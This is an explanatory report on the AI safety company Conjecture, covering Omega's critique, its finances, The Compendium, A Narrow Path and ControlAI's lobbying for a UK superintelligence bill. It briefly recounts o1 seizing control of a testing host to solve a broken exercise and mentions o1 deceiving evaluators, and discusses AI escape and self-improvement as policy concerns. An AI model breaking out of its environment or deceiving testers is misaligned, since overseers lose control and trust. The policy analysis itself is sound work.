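Omega was an account on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Its two main writers were a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person who knew the effective altruism community. They published the critique on 12 June 2023, as the second in a series on safety organisations with more than $10 million a year in funding, after one on Redwood. They stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, and warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

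Omega wrote the series for people looking for their first job in AI safety. Such people often choose employers by reputation, while insiders share their criticisms privately. Omega used published research, interviews and press articles, and spoke to employees and other well-informed people. They showed drafts to Conjecture and a small group of experienced researchers before publishing. Omega later said that over 90 per cent of the post came from public information and their own views, but readers could not check the private conversations in which they had formed some of those views.

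Omega criticised Conjecture's research most harshly. They thought that all of its public research combined fell short of a workshop paper, which needs less novelty than a full conference paper. They complained that Conjecture's writers left their assumptions unclear, picked favourable evidence and did not say how confident they were. Conjecture had already admitted that its 2022 research was weak, but thought the problem was that it had spent too long polishing its posts, whereas Omega found many of them hard to follow. Omega also thought that none of the company's leaders had a research record comparable to Paul Christiano's when he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

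Omega thought Conjecture had hired too fast, growing from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22 before it had a promising line of research. Start-ups usually try to stay small until they have a product that people want. Omega argued that this matters even more in alignment, where it is harder to tell whether an idea is working. A large team is also harder to redirect, because managers have more people to look after and researchers defend their own projects. Conjecture had this difficulty when it changed to cognitive emulation, and many of its interpretability researchers left rather than switch.

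The critique also connected the founders' control to the company's secrecy. Employees sometimes restrain a technology company, as when protests by Google's staff led it to withdraw from Project Maven, a military programme. Under Conjecture's infohazard policy, most employees could not see enough of the company's work to know whether to protest, and only Leahy could see all of it. The policy was not legally binding, so the company's owners could drop it.

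Venture capitalists owned about a third of the company, according to Omega. They could not outvote the founders, but Conjecture would need to impress investors whenever it wanted more money. Omega feared that Conjecture's products would disappoint and that it would start building larger models to improve them. Leahy had said in 2022 that his investors wanted to see progress more than early profits. There is no public sign that Conjecture ever joined the race to build larger models. It may have held back partly because it was short of money, as Leahy said in December 2024 that it could not afford to train a model from scratch.

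Omega, relying partly on confidential sources, also accused Leahy of inconsistency and of misrepresenting the company. They concluded that most people should work elsewhere and that funders should wait until Conjecture had dealt with the main concerns.

### Springing governance

Omega proposed "springing governance" as a remedy for founder control. A company using it writes a trigger into its charter, such as a certain valuation or signs that AGI is imminent. When the trigger is met, voting power passes to an independent board, but the owners keep the financial value of their shares.

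Suppose the founders hold 65 per cent of the shares and investors hold 35 per cent. The founders can win any ordinary vote until an investor buys shares at a valuation of $1 billion, which triggers the transfer of voting control to the board. If another company offers $2 billion for the business after that, the founders are still entitled to $1.3 billion, but the board decides whether to accept.

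A good trigger is hard to choose. A valuation is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, since a small company might make a dangerous discovery. Signs of imminent AGI are more relevant, but someone has to decide when they have appeared. Miotti and Alfour had published *AGI in sight* four months before the critique, so by their own account the founders might already have had to hand over their votes. Omega would also have let Conjecture choose the board's members, so the choice of people would have mattered as much as the rule.

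Omega thought Conjecture's structure was "notably worse" than that of OpenAI, where a non-profit controlled the commercial arm. One commenter found this absurd, because OpenAI's charter had not stopped it from creating a for-profit business. The commenter thought Conjecture's infohazard policy put it far ahead of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Omega replied that a policy without legal force was weaker than either company's governance. Five months later, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week of his dismissal. An independent board may need more than formal voting power to restrain a popular founder.

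Conjecture did not move towards an independent board in the following years. According to Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a profile that draws on Britain's official company register, Black resigned as a director in December 2023. By January 2026 Leahy was the only officer it listed.

### The reply and the comments

Conjecture's executives called the draft "a hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. They objected that Omega was attacking strategies the company had abandoned, and claimed that most of the material came from confidential discussions in August 2022. Those discussions included the FTX Future Fund's staff and about 15 people who recommended grants for it. The executives offered to publish the discussions if the other participants agreed. They also offered to debate anyone in public and to help write a questionnaire that every AI organisation would answer.

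Omega denied that most of the post came from those discussions. They removed one reference to a private conversation and some figures about Conjecture's growth plans, and made the tone more neutral. They refused Conjecture's request to rewrite the post as a set of questions, and said they had no time for a public debate.

The executives mainly argued that Omega had picked the wrong target. In their view, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it, so anyone worried about a race should push for a ban. Omega rightly answered that other companies' faults did not excuse Conjecture's. In their reply, the executives did not explain how Conjecture would balance profit and safety or why it had hired so quickly. If leaders' wishes matter more than investors' demands, it is also more important that somebody can overrule the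 leaders.

Some commenters defended Conjecture's way of doing research. A reader named Marius, who had doubts about cognitive emulation, called the research approach "hits-based", meaning that a few large successes are supposed to make up for many failures. After the polytope work, Conjecture had tried a new idea every two weeks or so, published preliminary results and moved on if they were not promising enough. Marius thought it was unfair to judge such posts as if they were conference papers. He also liked that Conjecture published early, because others could criticise the ideas sooner.

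Another reader, Rohin, asked how funders were supposed to choose between organisations without looking at their results. He thought defenders of Conjecture should give reasons to expect future success. Marius replied that a good process can count as a reason before there are any results, and gave ARC as an example. Omega answered that ARC's theory team had only three people, and that Omega would be disappointed in ARC too if it had ten times as many and had spent nearly $10 million. Marius estimated that only about eight people at Conjecture had worked on its public research, which makes the difference in team size much smaller.

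Marius also said he knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's preliminary work, including its work on sparse autoencoders. Other laboratories later used sparse autoencoders widely, which strengthens this part of his case. Conjecture had at least one success, and Omega's standard was badly suited to recognising it. But Sharkey, who led that work, had already left, so it helped the field more than the company.

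Marius eventually accepted that Omega had been entitled to advise people against working at Conjecture, though he would have worded the advice differently. Omega revised the advice to acknowledge that the company might suit a few people, particularly those excited by cognitive emulation and able to work without much guidance.

Accounts of working at Conjecture differed widely. A current employee wrote that they enjoyed the job and had grown in it, and that all six colleagues they had asked enjoyed working there too. A former employee broadly agreed and recommended the company. Another commenter had heard at least half a dozen stories from people who had worked there or considered it, none of them positive. The commenter also said Conjecture had cancelled an interpretability workshop after some participants had already flown to Britain. Neither set of stories is a representative sample. People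 who stay tend to be happier than those who leave, and may not want to complain to a colleague who plans to report their answers.

Omega's anonymity caused a separate argument. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* proposed that a small panel of trusted people check anonymous critics' credentials and conflicts of interest. Such a panel would have helped, because readers could not tell whether Omega's writers worked for a rival. But the post itself came from a throwaway account, which one commenter took as a sign that fear of the consequences was widespread. Omega admitted they should have explained at the start why they were writing the series. One reader offered to help with future posts and said they had been thinking of writing up their own substantial concerns about Conjecture.

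### Money and staff after 2022

The $10 million from 2022 might have lasted about 2.3 years if each of the company's 22 employees cost $200,000 a year, including their share of offices and computing. Total spending would then be $4.4 million a year. At Omega's higher figure of $300,000 per employee, the money would have lasted about a year and a half.

Conjecture's filings suggest that it had raised a good deal more than $10 million by the end of 2023. Endole gives figures for the end of 2024 and the changes over the year, from which the figures for the end of 2023 follow:

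| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £7.7 million | £2.9 million |
| Total assets | £8.9 million | £4.3 million |
| Liabilities | £21.1 million | £0.4 million |
| Assets minus liabilities | −£12.2 million | £4.0 million |
| Employees | 25 | 21 |

Conjecture had nearly $10 million in the bank at the end of 2023, at an exchange rate of about $1.27 to the pound. By then it had been paying staff for almost two years, so it must have received other money.

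Conjecture's liabilities fell by £20.8 million in 2024, but its cash fell by only £4.8 million, so it cannot have repaid most of them out of its bank balance. Investors in young companies often put in money that counts as debt until it converts into shares. If that happened here, Conjecture may have received up to about $27 million in this form, including some or all of the original $10 million. The jobs site Rocketlist gives a similar figure for total funding, $25 million, but does not list the rounds. The fall in liabilities could also reflect a loan that the lender wrote off.

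Conjecture's cash fell during 2024 by about £210,000 (about $265,000) per employee, so the assumed $200,000 was a little low. At the 2024 rate, the remaining £2.9 million would have lasted about seven months, until the summer of 2025. But the company filed its accounts that October and was still active in January 2026, so it must have cut spending, sold other assets or found new money. The filings do not include its sales, and neither they nor the company's public statements show that customers ever paid for much of the research.

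In March 2026, when Leahy announced that the Conjecture chapter was coming to an end, Conjecture's website showed no article from after December 2024. Built In London listed 17 employees that month, and Rocketlist listed 18 employees and six open jobs in June, but such sites are often slow to remove old information. Conjecture survived as a legal entity until at least January 2026, but a company can stay on the official register long after it stops operating. It is uncertain whether Conjecture still does any business in late 2026.

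## The case made to the public in The Compendium and A Narrow Path

While Conjecture's cash was running down in 2024, its leaders were trying to persuade people outside the AI field. They made most of their case in two texts published that October. *A Narrow Path*, published early in the month by Andrea Miotti's organization ControlAI, is a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. *The Compendium*, published a few weeks later, explains to readers who know nothing about AI why anyone would want such a plan.

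### An argument for newcomers

Miotti wrote *The Compendium* with Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi. In a November 2024 interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, Leahy said the idea was his but that he had probably not contributed the most. He thought the existing arguments were scattered across blog posts and interviews, often in needlessly technical language. He also thought conflicts of interest kept many people from discussing the politics of AI. He said he could criticise anyone because his money didn't really depend on anyone. That was an exaggeration, since he ran a company that needed investors, but Conjecture did not rely on grants from the safety funders he criticised.

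The Compendium, by Leahy and colleagues, starts from Conjecture's technical claim that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to align it. A reader could accept this and still decide to support existing safety research and voluntary policies. The Compendium therefore adds a political claim, that the companies racing to build AGI have co-opted many of these efforts. It concludes that the public must oppose the race itself and build global institutions able to govern it.

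They called the text a living document and invited corrections. Readers soon found that it had mixed up two sizes of GPT-2 when giving the cost of training, and had wrongly described a cluster of chips at Meta as the first of its size. The authors fixed both errors in an early patch. Another reader objected to their account of deception by OpenAI's o1 model, because the evaluators had induced the behaviour while testing the model's abilities. The authors promised to reread the sources. None of this affects the main argument, but newcomers would have been unlikely to spot the errors.

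### Five groups in the race

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that economics alone cannot explain the race, because building AGI made little commercial sense when it began. *The Compendium* divides the people behind it into five overlapping groups:

- Utopists believe that AGI will bring a wonderful future if the right people build it first. Leahy put Anthropic, many people at OpenAI and the effective altruists here.
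- Big Tech companies want power. They now supply most of the resources, through Microsoft's backing of OpenAI, Amazon's of Anthropic and Google's ownership of DeepMind.
- Accelerationists think new technology is always good and oppose limits on it.
- Zealots want AI to replace humanity. Leahy considered this group small, but included Google's co-founder Larry Page and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson".
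- Opportunists follow the money, and many worked on blockchain before.

In this account, the utopists began the race, Big Tech then paid for it, and the utopists are now trying to bring in governments. Leahy considered the utopists the biggest problem because people who expect a perfect future can justify almost anything to reach it. He thought large companies were more ruthless but more predictable, and therefore easier to regulate.

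He did not think most of these people were wicked. Each developer has reasons to race, and anyone who cares enough about the danger to leave opens a position for someone who cares less. He would likewise learn nothing from an oil executive who played down climate change, because nobody who thought otherwise would have the job.

This is a good reason to discount developers' reassurances. But the same reasoning applies to Conjecture, as a reader of its staff survey had pointed out. It also makes Leahy's account of motives difficult to disprove, because only a developer's actions could count against it. If a developer plays down the danger, that can be attributed to selection, and if a developer warns about it but keeps building, that can be attributed to utopian ambition.

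Some readers thought the account unfair. One complained that the prologue falsely made developers sound like evil people trying to cause harm, and that this was likely to make others stop reading. Leahy and colleagues replied that they had chosen the prologue's adversarial tone on purpose and would wait to see whether it put people off.

The AI researcher David Krueger described similar motives in testimony to Canada's parliament (reproduced by openparliament.ca). He listed the fear that someone else will build the technology, the desire for money and, for some, the wish to see AI replace humanity. He also said developers generally do not believe the race can be stopped, which he called a mistake. People who feel trapped may respond to a credible offer to stop everyone at once, even if committed utopists do not.

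Leahy said that a developer who sincerely wanted to end the race would go to the president, the United Nations and every newspaper, shouting for help. Two years later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI about how far and how fast the race could safely go. The article supports Leahy's view that incentives trap individual companies. It fits less well with his claim that utopian ideology is the main force, although people can ask others to slow them down and still carry on.

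### Dividing the safety movement

Leahy also wanted to "drive a wedge" between people who thought they were allies. He said officials in Washington were often confused when someone from the AI safety movement told them that AI could kill everybody, but said no when they asked whether they should ban it. He blamed an alliance around Anthropic, effective altruism and the funder Open Philanthropy. In his view, it contained two factions, one that wants to stop AGI and one that accepts it as long as the right people are in control. He argued that the factions could not work together until they noticed that they disagreed.

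ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* supplies material for this criticism by comparing AI companies' statements with their later conduct. It notes, for example, that OpenAI spoke in favour of regulation but lobbied the European Union to weaken its rules. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly accuses Anthropic of changing its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them, and of benefiting from comparison with even less careful rivals.

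*The Compendium* called the AI companies' approach to risk reactive. One reader, defending Anthropic, replied that under a responsible scaling policy a developer defines dangerous levels of ability in advance and promises to have safeguards in place before it passes them. The reader also thought it sensible to revise such a policy as evidence came in, especially if it might later become law. The reader added that a quotation about Anthropic's reluctance to publish capabilities work looked worse without its context. In the full passage, Anthropic explained that it had held back its first Claude model in 2022 and released it once rival models had narrowed the gap.

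The reader had a fair point about the quotation. Leahy and colleagues have a better answer on scaling policies, because they ask what happens after a developer detects a dangerous ability. If other companies can keep building, one company's promise to stop does not remove the danger. Leahy and colleagues thought almost any adequate response would need measures like those in *A Narrow Path*.

### Whether to race China

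Leahy's harshest criticism was of the "entente" strategy, the idea that the United States and its allies should reach advanced AI before China. He accused Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and parts of RAND, an American policy research organisation, of deceiving or frightening the US government into a race. He compared the strategy to Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, which critics feared would provoke a Soviet attack before the shield was ready.

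Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used competition with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. It also accepts that some people who make this argument sincerely believe it. The article therefore supports the claim that the argument is useful to the industry, but not Leahy's claim that its supporters know it is false.

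Leahy's stronger argument was that the race to AGI is not a prisoner's dilemma, although people often call it one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Leahy argued that if China builds AGI that nobody can control, everyone dies, and that America joining the race would only make this happen slightly sooner.

Whether he is right depends on how likely extinction is. Suppose a government gives a value of 100 to surviving as the dominant power, 70 to surviving in today's balance of power, 40 to surviving under its rival's dominance and 0 to extinction. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning, and the haste makes extinction more likely. The government's expected values are then:

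| Chance of extinction if one side races / if both do | Both stop | Race alone | Both race | Stop while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 70 | 90 | 56 | 36 |
| 50% / 60% | 70 | 50 | 28 | 20 |
| 100% / 100% | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The last row is Leahy's case, where racing gains nothing. In the middle row, a government should stop if its rival stops (70 against 50) but race if its rival races (28 against 20). It would want a ban only if it were confident that the other side was obeying it.

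With these values, racing alone stops being attractive once the chance of extinction passes 30 per cent. The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was far above that among Conjecture's staff and slightly below it at the 2026 summit on existential security. Two groups that both take the danger seriously could therefore disagree about whether a ban serves their country's interests.

Some of the same writers, including Miotti and Alfour, later sorted people by what they predict instead of by their motives. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes three positions. Under the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI could easily overcome all its opponents. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence, and under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without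 transforming civilisation. Sorting people by prediction is easier to defend than the five groups, because evidence can count against a prediction without anyone guessing what a developer secretly wants.

### What the reader should do

*The Compendium* asks readers to talk about the danger with friends and in public, organise with others and take part in politics. One reader liked having specific suggestions but found them an anticlimax, because *The Compendium* had announced the most important problem in the world, said that nearly everyone was approaching it wrongly, and then recommended posting on Twitter. The reader asked whether anyone should really leave a good job for that.

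Leahy and colleagues replied that they had cut a section on how such actions add up to preventing extinction because they could not get it right in time. They agreed that public discussion would not be enough, but could not imagine any successful plan without widespread public concern. They had written mainly for newcomers and hoped to add larger projects for experienced people in a second version. One author also encouraged people to work in government if they were willing to challenge convenient solutions and to help officials before assuming those officials were hostile.

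Several readers thought the text never properly argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. It relied heavily on a comparison with the many species that humans have driven to extinction, and one reader pointed out that humans have also built nature reserves and are trying to bring back the mammoth. The authors said they had heard this complaint from several people, more often technical than not, and were improving the section. Leahy and colleagues still used the basic comparison in March 2025, when they described the danger on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* as "intelligence domination", with AI treating humans as humans treat less intelligent species.

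Other criticism was about persuasion. One reader said that laypeople immediately ask why an AI would want to kill anyone, and that the introduction should acknowledge how strange the idea sounds. An author answered that such hedging would make the writers seem less certain than they were. Another reader worried that an early reference to human evolution would put off the roughly 40 per cent of Americans who reject it, which started a long argument about how far to adapt a true message to its audience. A third predicted that the text would reach few people outside the movement. All these readers belonged to online forums where AI risk is a familiar subject, so their reactions are poor evidence of how the public received the text.

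### Twenty years without superintelligence

*A Narrow Path* follows on from *The Compendium*. It assumes that the risk of extinction is real and proposes a three-phase plan to remove it for at least 20 years without one country imposing its will on the rest. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and create regulators to prevent superintelligence. In Phase 1, they build international institutions so that rivalry between countries does not undo those rules. In Phase 2, scientists develop the foundations for powerful AI that stays under human control, including a way to measure intelligence.

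In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said he expected superintelligence within three to 15 years unless someone prevented it. He called the 20-year figure a "forcing function", because a definite period makes it possible to check whether each measure, and the whole set, would last that long. He also thought that governments need many years to create institutions, and that people usually underestimate how long such projects take. The figure therefore does not rest on a forecast that scientists will have solved alignment by then.

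### What the plan would ban

Phase 0 has four main conditions. Three are bans on building AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of their environment, and "unbounded" AIs, whose abilities the developer cannot predict. The fourth requires countries to limit the general intelligence of AI systems so that no system becomes superhuman across most tasks.

The first condition connects the aims of the two texts. *The Compendium* opposes the race to AGI, while ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence. If AGI would quickly turn itself into superintelligence, a ban on superintelligence is useless unless it also prevents AGI from doing this.

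An early critic thought the condition would be too unpopular to enact or, if relaxed, too weak to matter. The authors had tried to narrow it with the idea of "found systems", which developers produce through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them line by line. The rule applies when one found system improves another. In the interview, Miotti gave enough examples to show roughly where the line falls:

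| Activity | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Using AI to transcribe a meeting of AI developers | Legal |
| Using AI to design computer chips | Legal under this condition |
| People improving an AI themselves | Legal under this condition |
| A program that only finds signs of cancer in images | Legal |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins | Legal |
| GPT-4 giving considerable help in building GPT-5 | Banned |
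| A general model whose developer cannot rule out help with biological weapons | Banned |

Courts would settle the cases in between. There would be many, since OpenAI and Anthropic, as Miotti noted, already used their current models to speed up the engineers building the next ones.

To show that the second condition was needed, he described a security exercise that OpenAI had given to o1. The exercise was broken, so o1 gained control of the machine hosting it, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that. It crossed a boundary that its testers had expected to hold, though it did not leave OpenAI's server.

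The ban on unbounded systems resembles the principle behind cognitive emulation. An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will carry before anyone builds it, and Miotti wanted AI developers to work out the limits of their systems in a similar way. He thought even a general system might qualify as bounded. For instance, a developer could show that a model had not been trained on any chemistry, and so could not help with chemical weapons. This evidence would be weaker than it sounds, because a user might paste a chemistry textbook into the conversation.

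Miotti stressed that ControlAI did not want to stop all AI development. He said that at current rates AI would automate the vast majority of labour in those 20 years even without superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, because AI research is also labour, and a system that can do most office work is probably close to one that can improve AI. As the permitted systems become more useful, the ban depends more on regulators' ability to distinguish them from systems that can improve AI.

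### Licences and limits on computing power

A policy brief by ControlAI gives this task to national regulators independent of the industry, which countries could create from their existing AI safety institutes. A developer would need a licence once its model passed a set amount of computing power or a set score on tests of general intelligence. The regulator would check the model before, during and after development.

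*Keep the Future Human*, a comparable proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, shows how a computing limit might work. Its section "Example implementation of a gate closure" uses a limit of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, according to a reader of *The Compendium*. A data centre with 100,000 of them would take about nine and a half months to reach the limit, and a site of that size would be difficult to hide while it ran for so long.

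But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, then after three years the same data centre could train an equally capable model in 36 days, using an eighth of the legal limit. After 20 years, one chip could do it in about four weeks. Progress might well slow down, particularly under a ban, but regulators would almost certainly have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more companies and laboratories under their control.

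Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for this kind of failure, in which a law relies on a measurable stand-in that stops tracking what the law was meant to control, and discusses computing limits as an example. Miotti accepted the problem, telling the Future of Life Institute that computing power was the best stand-in available but could not be the only safeguard, since o1 had become more capable partly by using more computing power after training. This is why the plan also bans particular abilities. Those bans go out of date more slowly, but a regulator has to test a model to check its abilities, whereas it can count chips from outside.

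### Whether a ban could hold

Miotti modelled his international proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A new agency would monitor stocks of AI chips and check that each country licensed its developers properly, and countries would also monitor one another. He thought this was practical because advanced chips are physical and expensive, sit in large data centres and come from very few suppliers. Krueger told Canadian legislators that the race could not continue at anything like its current pace without huge stocks of chips and the energy to run them.

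Some people object that a body able to stop anyone on Earth from building superintelligence would have authoritarian power. Miotti answered that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their back garden either, and few people call that tyranny. He also argued that delay would make this problem worse. As long as dangerous AI needs a few large data centres, governments can leave everyone else alone. Once developers have published the parameters of dangerous systems for anyone to run, governments could control their use only by watching ordinary people's computers. This is a strong argument for acting early, but if the computing power needed to build dangerous AI keeps falling, the plan could eventually require the same surveillance.

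It is also unclear why states would join and stay. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) reviewed the plan's six policies and found that states needed more incentives to sign, that the licensing system was unfair and that the rules on AI capabilities were technically unsound. The paper recommended starting oversight at chip manufacturing. Under the plan, national regulators would also be independent of political decisions, which is hard to achieve in most countries and especially in China, where the Communist Party stands above the state.

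Nuclear controls are a partly encouraging precedent. They have kept the number of nuclear states small, though India, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons despite them. The world survived each of those failures, but if ControlAI is right about the danger of superintelligence, a ban on it would have to work every time.

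## How ControlAI campaigns, and the bill it drafted

*A Narrow Path* could take effect only if legislators adopted it. For the next two years ControlAI tried to persuade them, first in Britain and later in Canada, Germany and the United States. In September 2026 a British MP introduced a bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to make developing superintelligence a crime.

### A group that came out of Conjecture

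According to Longterm Wiki, ControlAI dates from 2023 and emerged from Conjecture. ControlAI's founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, previously ran Conjecture's policy work. He was already leading ControlAI when he wrote *The Compendium* with Conjecture's founders. Leahy, who ran Conjecture until 2026, is now ControlAI's US director, according to *Connor Leahy*.

On paper, Conjecture is a for-profit company and ControlAI is a separate non-profit. Longterm Wiki classes ControlAI as a 501(c)(4), an American tax category for non-profits that campaign on political questions and need not publish their donors' names. The German parliament's lobbying register lists a Washington address for ControlAI and gives donations as its main source of money. The entry covers a financial year that ran only from February to December 2025, which suggests the American organisation was new, although the campaign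 was by then more than a year old. Neither source shows who paid for the campaign before then, when it was closest to Conjecture.

Little else is public about ControlAI's funding. Particle.news' *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Urge Binding Controls on Frontier AI*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as a backer. Longterm Wiki found no disclosed major funders and reported that ControlAI was trying to raise £1 million around the start of 2026. This is limited disclosure for a group whose leader helped write *The Compendium*, which blames conflicts of interest for much of what is wrong with AI policy.

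### The campaigns of 2023 and 2024

ControlAI's first campaign began in October 2023, shortly before the British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Anthropic had just published its responsible scaling policy, and the government was asking other companies for similar policies. ControlAI opposed governments endorsing such policies as the international standard because, it argued, they assume developers will keep building stronger systems and let each company decide when to stop. The declaration governments signed at Bletchley did not adopt scaling policies, though several companies published their own.

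That winter ControlAI turned to the European Union's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy wanted the developers of the largest general-purpose models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, and ControlAI campaigned against this exemption. The final Act imposes duties on these developers. Many larger organisations had fought for the same result, so the outcome is poor evidence of ControlAI's influence.

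In the first half of 2024 the group campaigned against deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, recordings or videos of real people. It wanted the law to apply to the companies that build and host the tools as well as the people who use them. Deepfakes have little to do with extinction, but voters had already seen the harm they do, and a law of this kind would have made AI developers responsible for how other people used their systems.

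### From a briefing to a signature

Late in 2024 ControlAI changed its method and began writing to British parliamentarians its staff had never met, offering to brief them individually on the risk that AI will cause human extinction. At the briefings, staff also asked them to support binding regulation in public. ControlAI starts with briefings because, according to its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or its risks.

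ControlAI's policy adviser Leticia García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had briefed over 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She held eight more meetings with parliamentary staff only.

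The totals then rose quickly:

| Date | Lawmakers briefed | Public supporters in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70, all British | |
| December 2025 | | Over 100 |
| January 2026 | Over 200, in several countries | Over 110 |
| March 2026 | 279, plus over 90 US congressional offices | |
| 5 May 2026 | | 125 |
| Later in 2026 | Over 400, in four countries | Over 125 |

All these figures come from ControlAI. The December total is from a blog post quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, the January figures are from ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, and the March figures are from Andrea Miotti (2026), *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*. Outsiders can't easily check how many briefings the group held or how long they lasted. The supporters are easier to check because ControlAI publishes their names, and several have spoken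 for the campaign in Parliament.

By January 2026 ControlAI had about one British supporter for every two lawmakers it had briefed in any country. That is a high rate for a campaign that started with unsolicited emails, though politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who don't. Of the 125 supporters in May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, so roughly 46 MPs had signed, about 7 per cent of the House of Commons.

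The statement the lawmakers signed asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, but does not call for a ban. Labour had made that promise in 2024 and had not produced a bill, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. The campaign goes further by also describing superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, but a lawmaker can agree with that and still prefer licences or compulsory tests to a ban.

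ControlAI also helps members of the public write to their representatives. It partly credits the "thousands of messages" lawmakers have received for its 125 supporters, but an outside assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, suggests that emails played a small part. The group had a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated five to ten supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most of the emails came in the second half of 2025 or later, after the briefings were well under way. An MP who has received 30 letters on a subject may also be more willing to accept a meeting about it, which an estimate of direct effects would miss.

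ControlAI's staff can cite polling to nervous politicians. In a survey that YouGov carried out for ControlAI in January 2025, 60 per cent of British adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. People can agree with a pollster without caring much about the issue, so these figures do not show that many would change their vote over AI. ControlAI also helps journalists and online video makers produce material on superintelligence. It says it has informed millions of people this way, but nobody has shown how many of them went on to take any action.

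The last step is to give supporters a law to propose. ControlAI first did this with an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, before drafting a full bill of its own. It worked on the amendment with Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and more than ten MPs from several parties backed it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains that ministers would have gained a last-resort power to order data centres to shut down in an emergency. The amendment also defined superintelligence, which no law had done.

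### A definition by outcome

ControlAI wrote the bill with Daniel Greenberg, a lawyer who specialises in parliamentary drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI had a complete draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, by May 2026, though Parliament could still change any of it. The definition in the version Sobel introduced, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), is nearly word for word the same.

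The draft defines superintelligence by the damage an AI system can do, rather than by how intelligent it is. A system counts if it can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court could therefore apply the definition without waiting for a way to measure intelligence, which *A Narrow Path* left scientists to work out.

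But the definition covers some systems that few people would call superintelligent. If a model could break into the network that police forces use to share records and lock the police out for a month, a prosecutor could argue that it met the test, even if it were mediocre at law, medicine and most other mental work. A developer might argue that a far more capable system doesn't meet the test because it is kept on an isolated computer and so "can" damage nothing.

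It is also hard to prove that a system is superintelligent. The surest way to learn whether it could defeat the army is to let it try, so a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would be very hard to enforce before the damage was done. Most of the draft deals with earlier stages of development.

### Precursors

The draft calls these earlier things precursors, and treats three kinds differently. Ministers could add to each list by regulation.

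| Precursor | What it covers at first | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power built for AI | Make suppliers keep records and report |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Make developers take precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | AI that does AI research largely by itself | Ban them |

The rules on resources resemble banks' duties to report suspicious payments. The Home Secretary would identify the suppliers with the largest share of the country's AI computing power. These suppliers would have to record who their customers were, how much computing power they used and, as far as the suppliers knew, what they used it for. They would also have to send the government regular returns. Every supplier, large or small, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the Act. The draft sets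 no limit on how much computing power a developer may use, so it contains no figure that could become outdated.

Under the draft, an AI system has one of the four skills only if it can use that skill "independently". A chatbot that polishes a letter for a swindler is not acting independently, because the swindler is still in charge. An AI that picks the victims, writes the letters and tells a person to post them does meet the test, because the draft ignores human help that is "nominal or perfunctory" or that merely carries out the system's instructions.

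Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding these skills in training, and watch for other abilities likely to improve them. The last requirement could affect almost any general model. A model that gets better at writing software will usually get better at finding weaknesses in it, and one that explains things more clearly may also be more persuasive. If a developer's work leads to a material improvement in one of the four skills, the draft presumes a substantial risk that the work could help bring about superintelligence. A prosecutor would then have to show that a reasonable developer would have weighed the risk and stopped. The reach of these rules depends on the regulations ministers write, but strict ones could halt work in Britain on general models far weaker than superintelligence.

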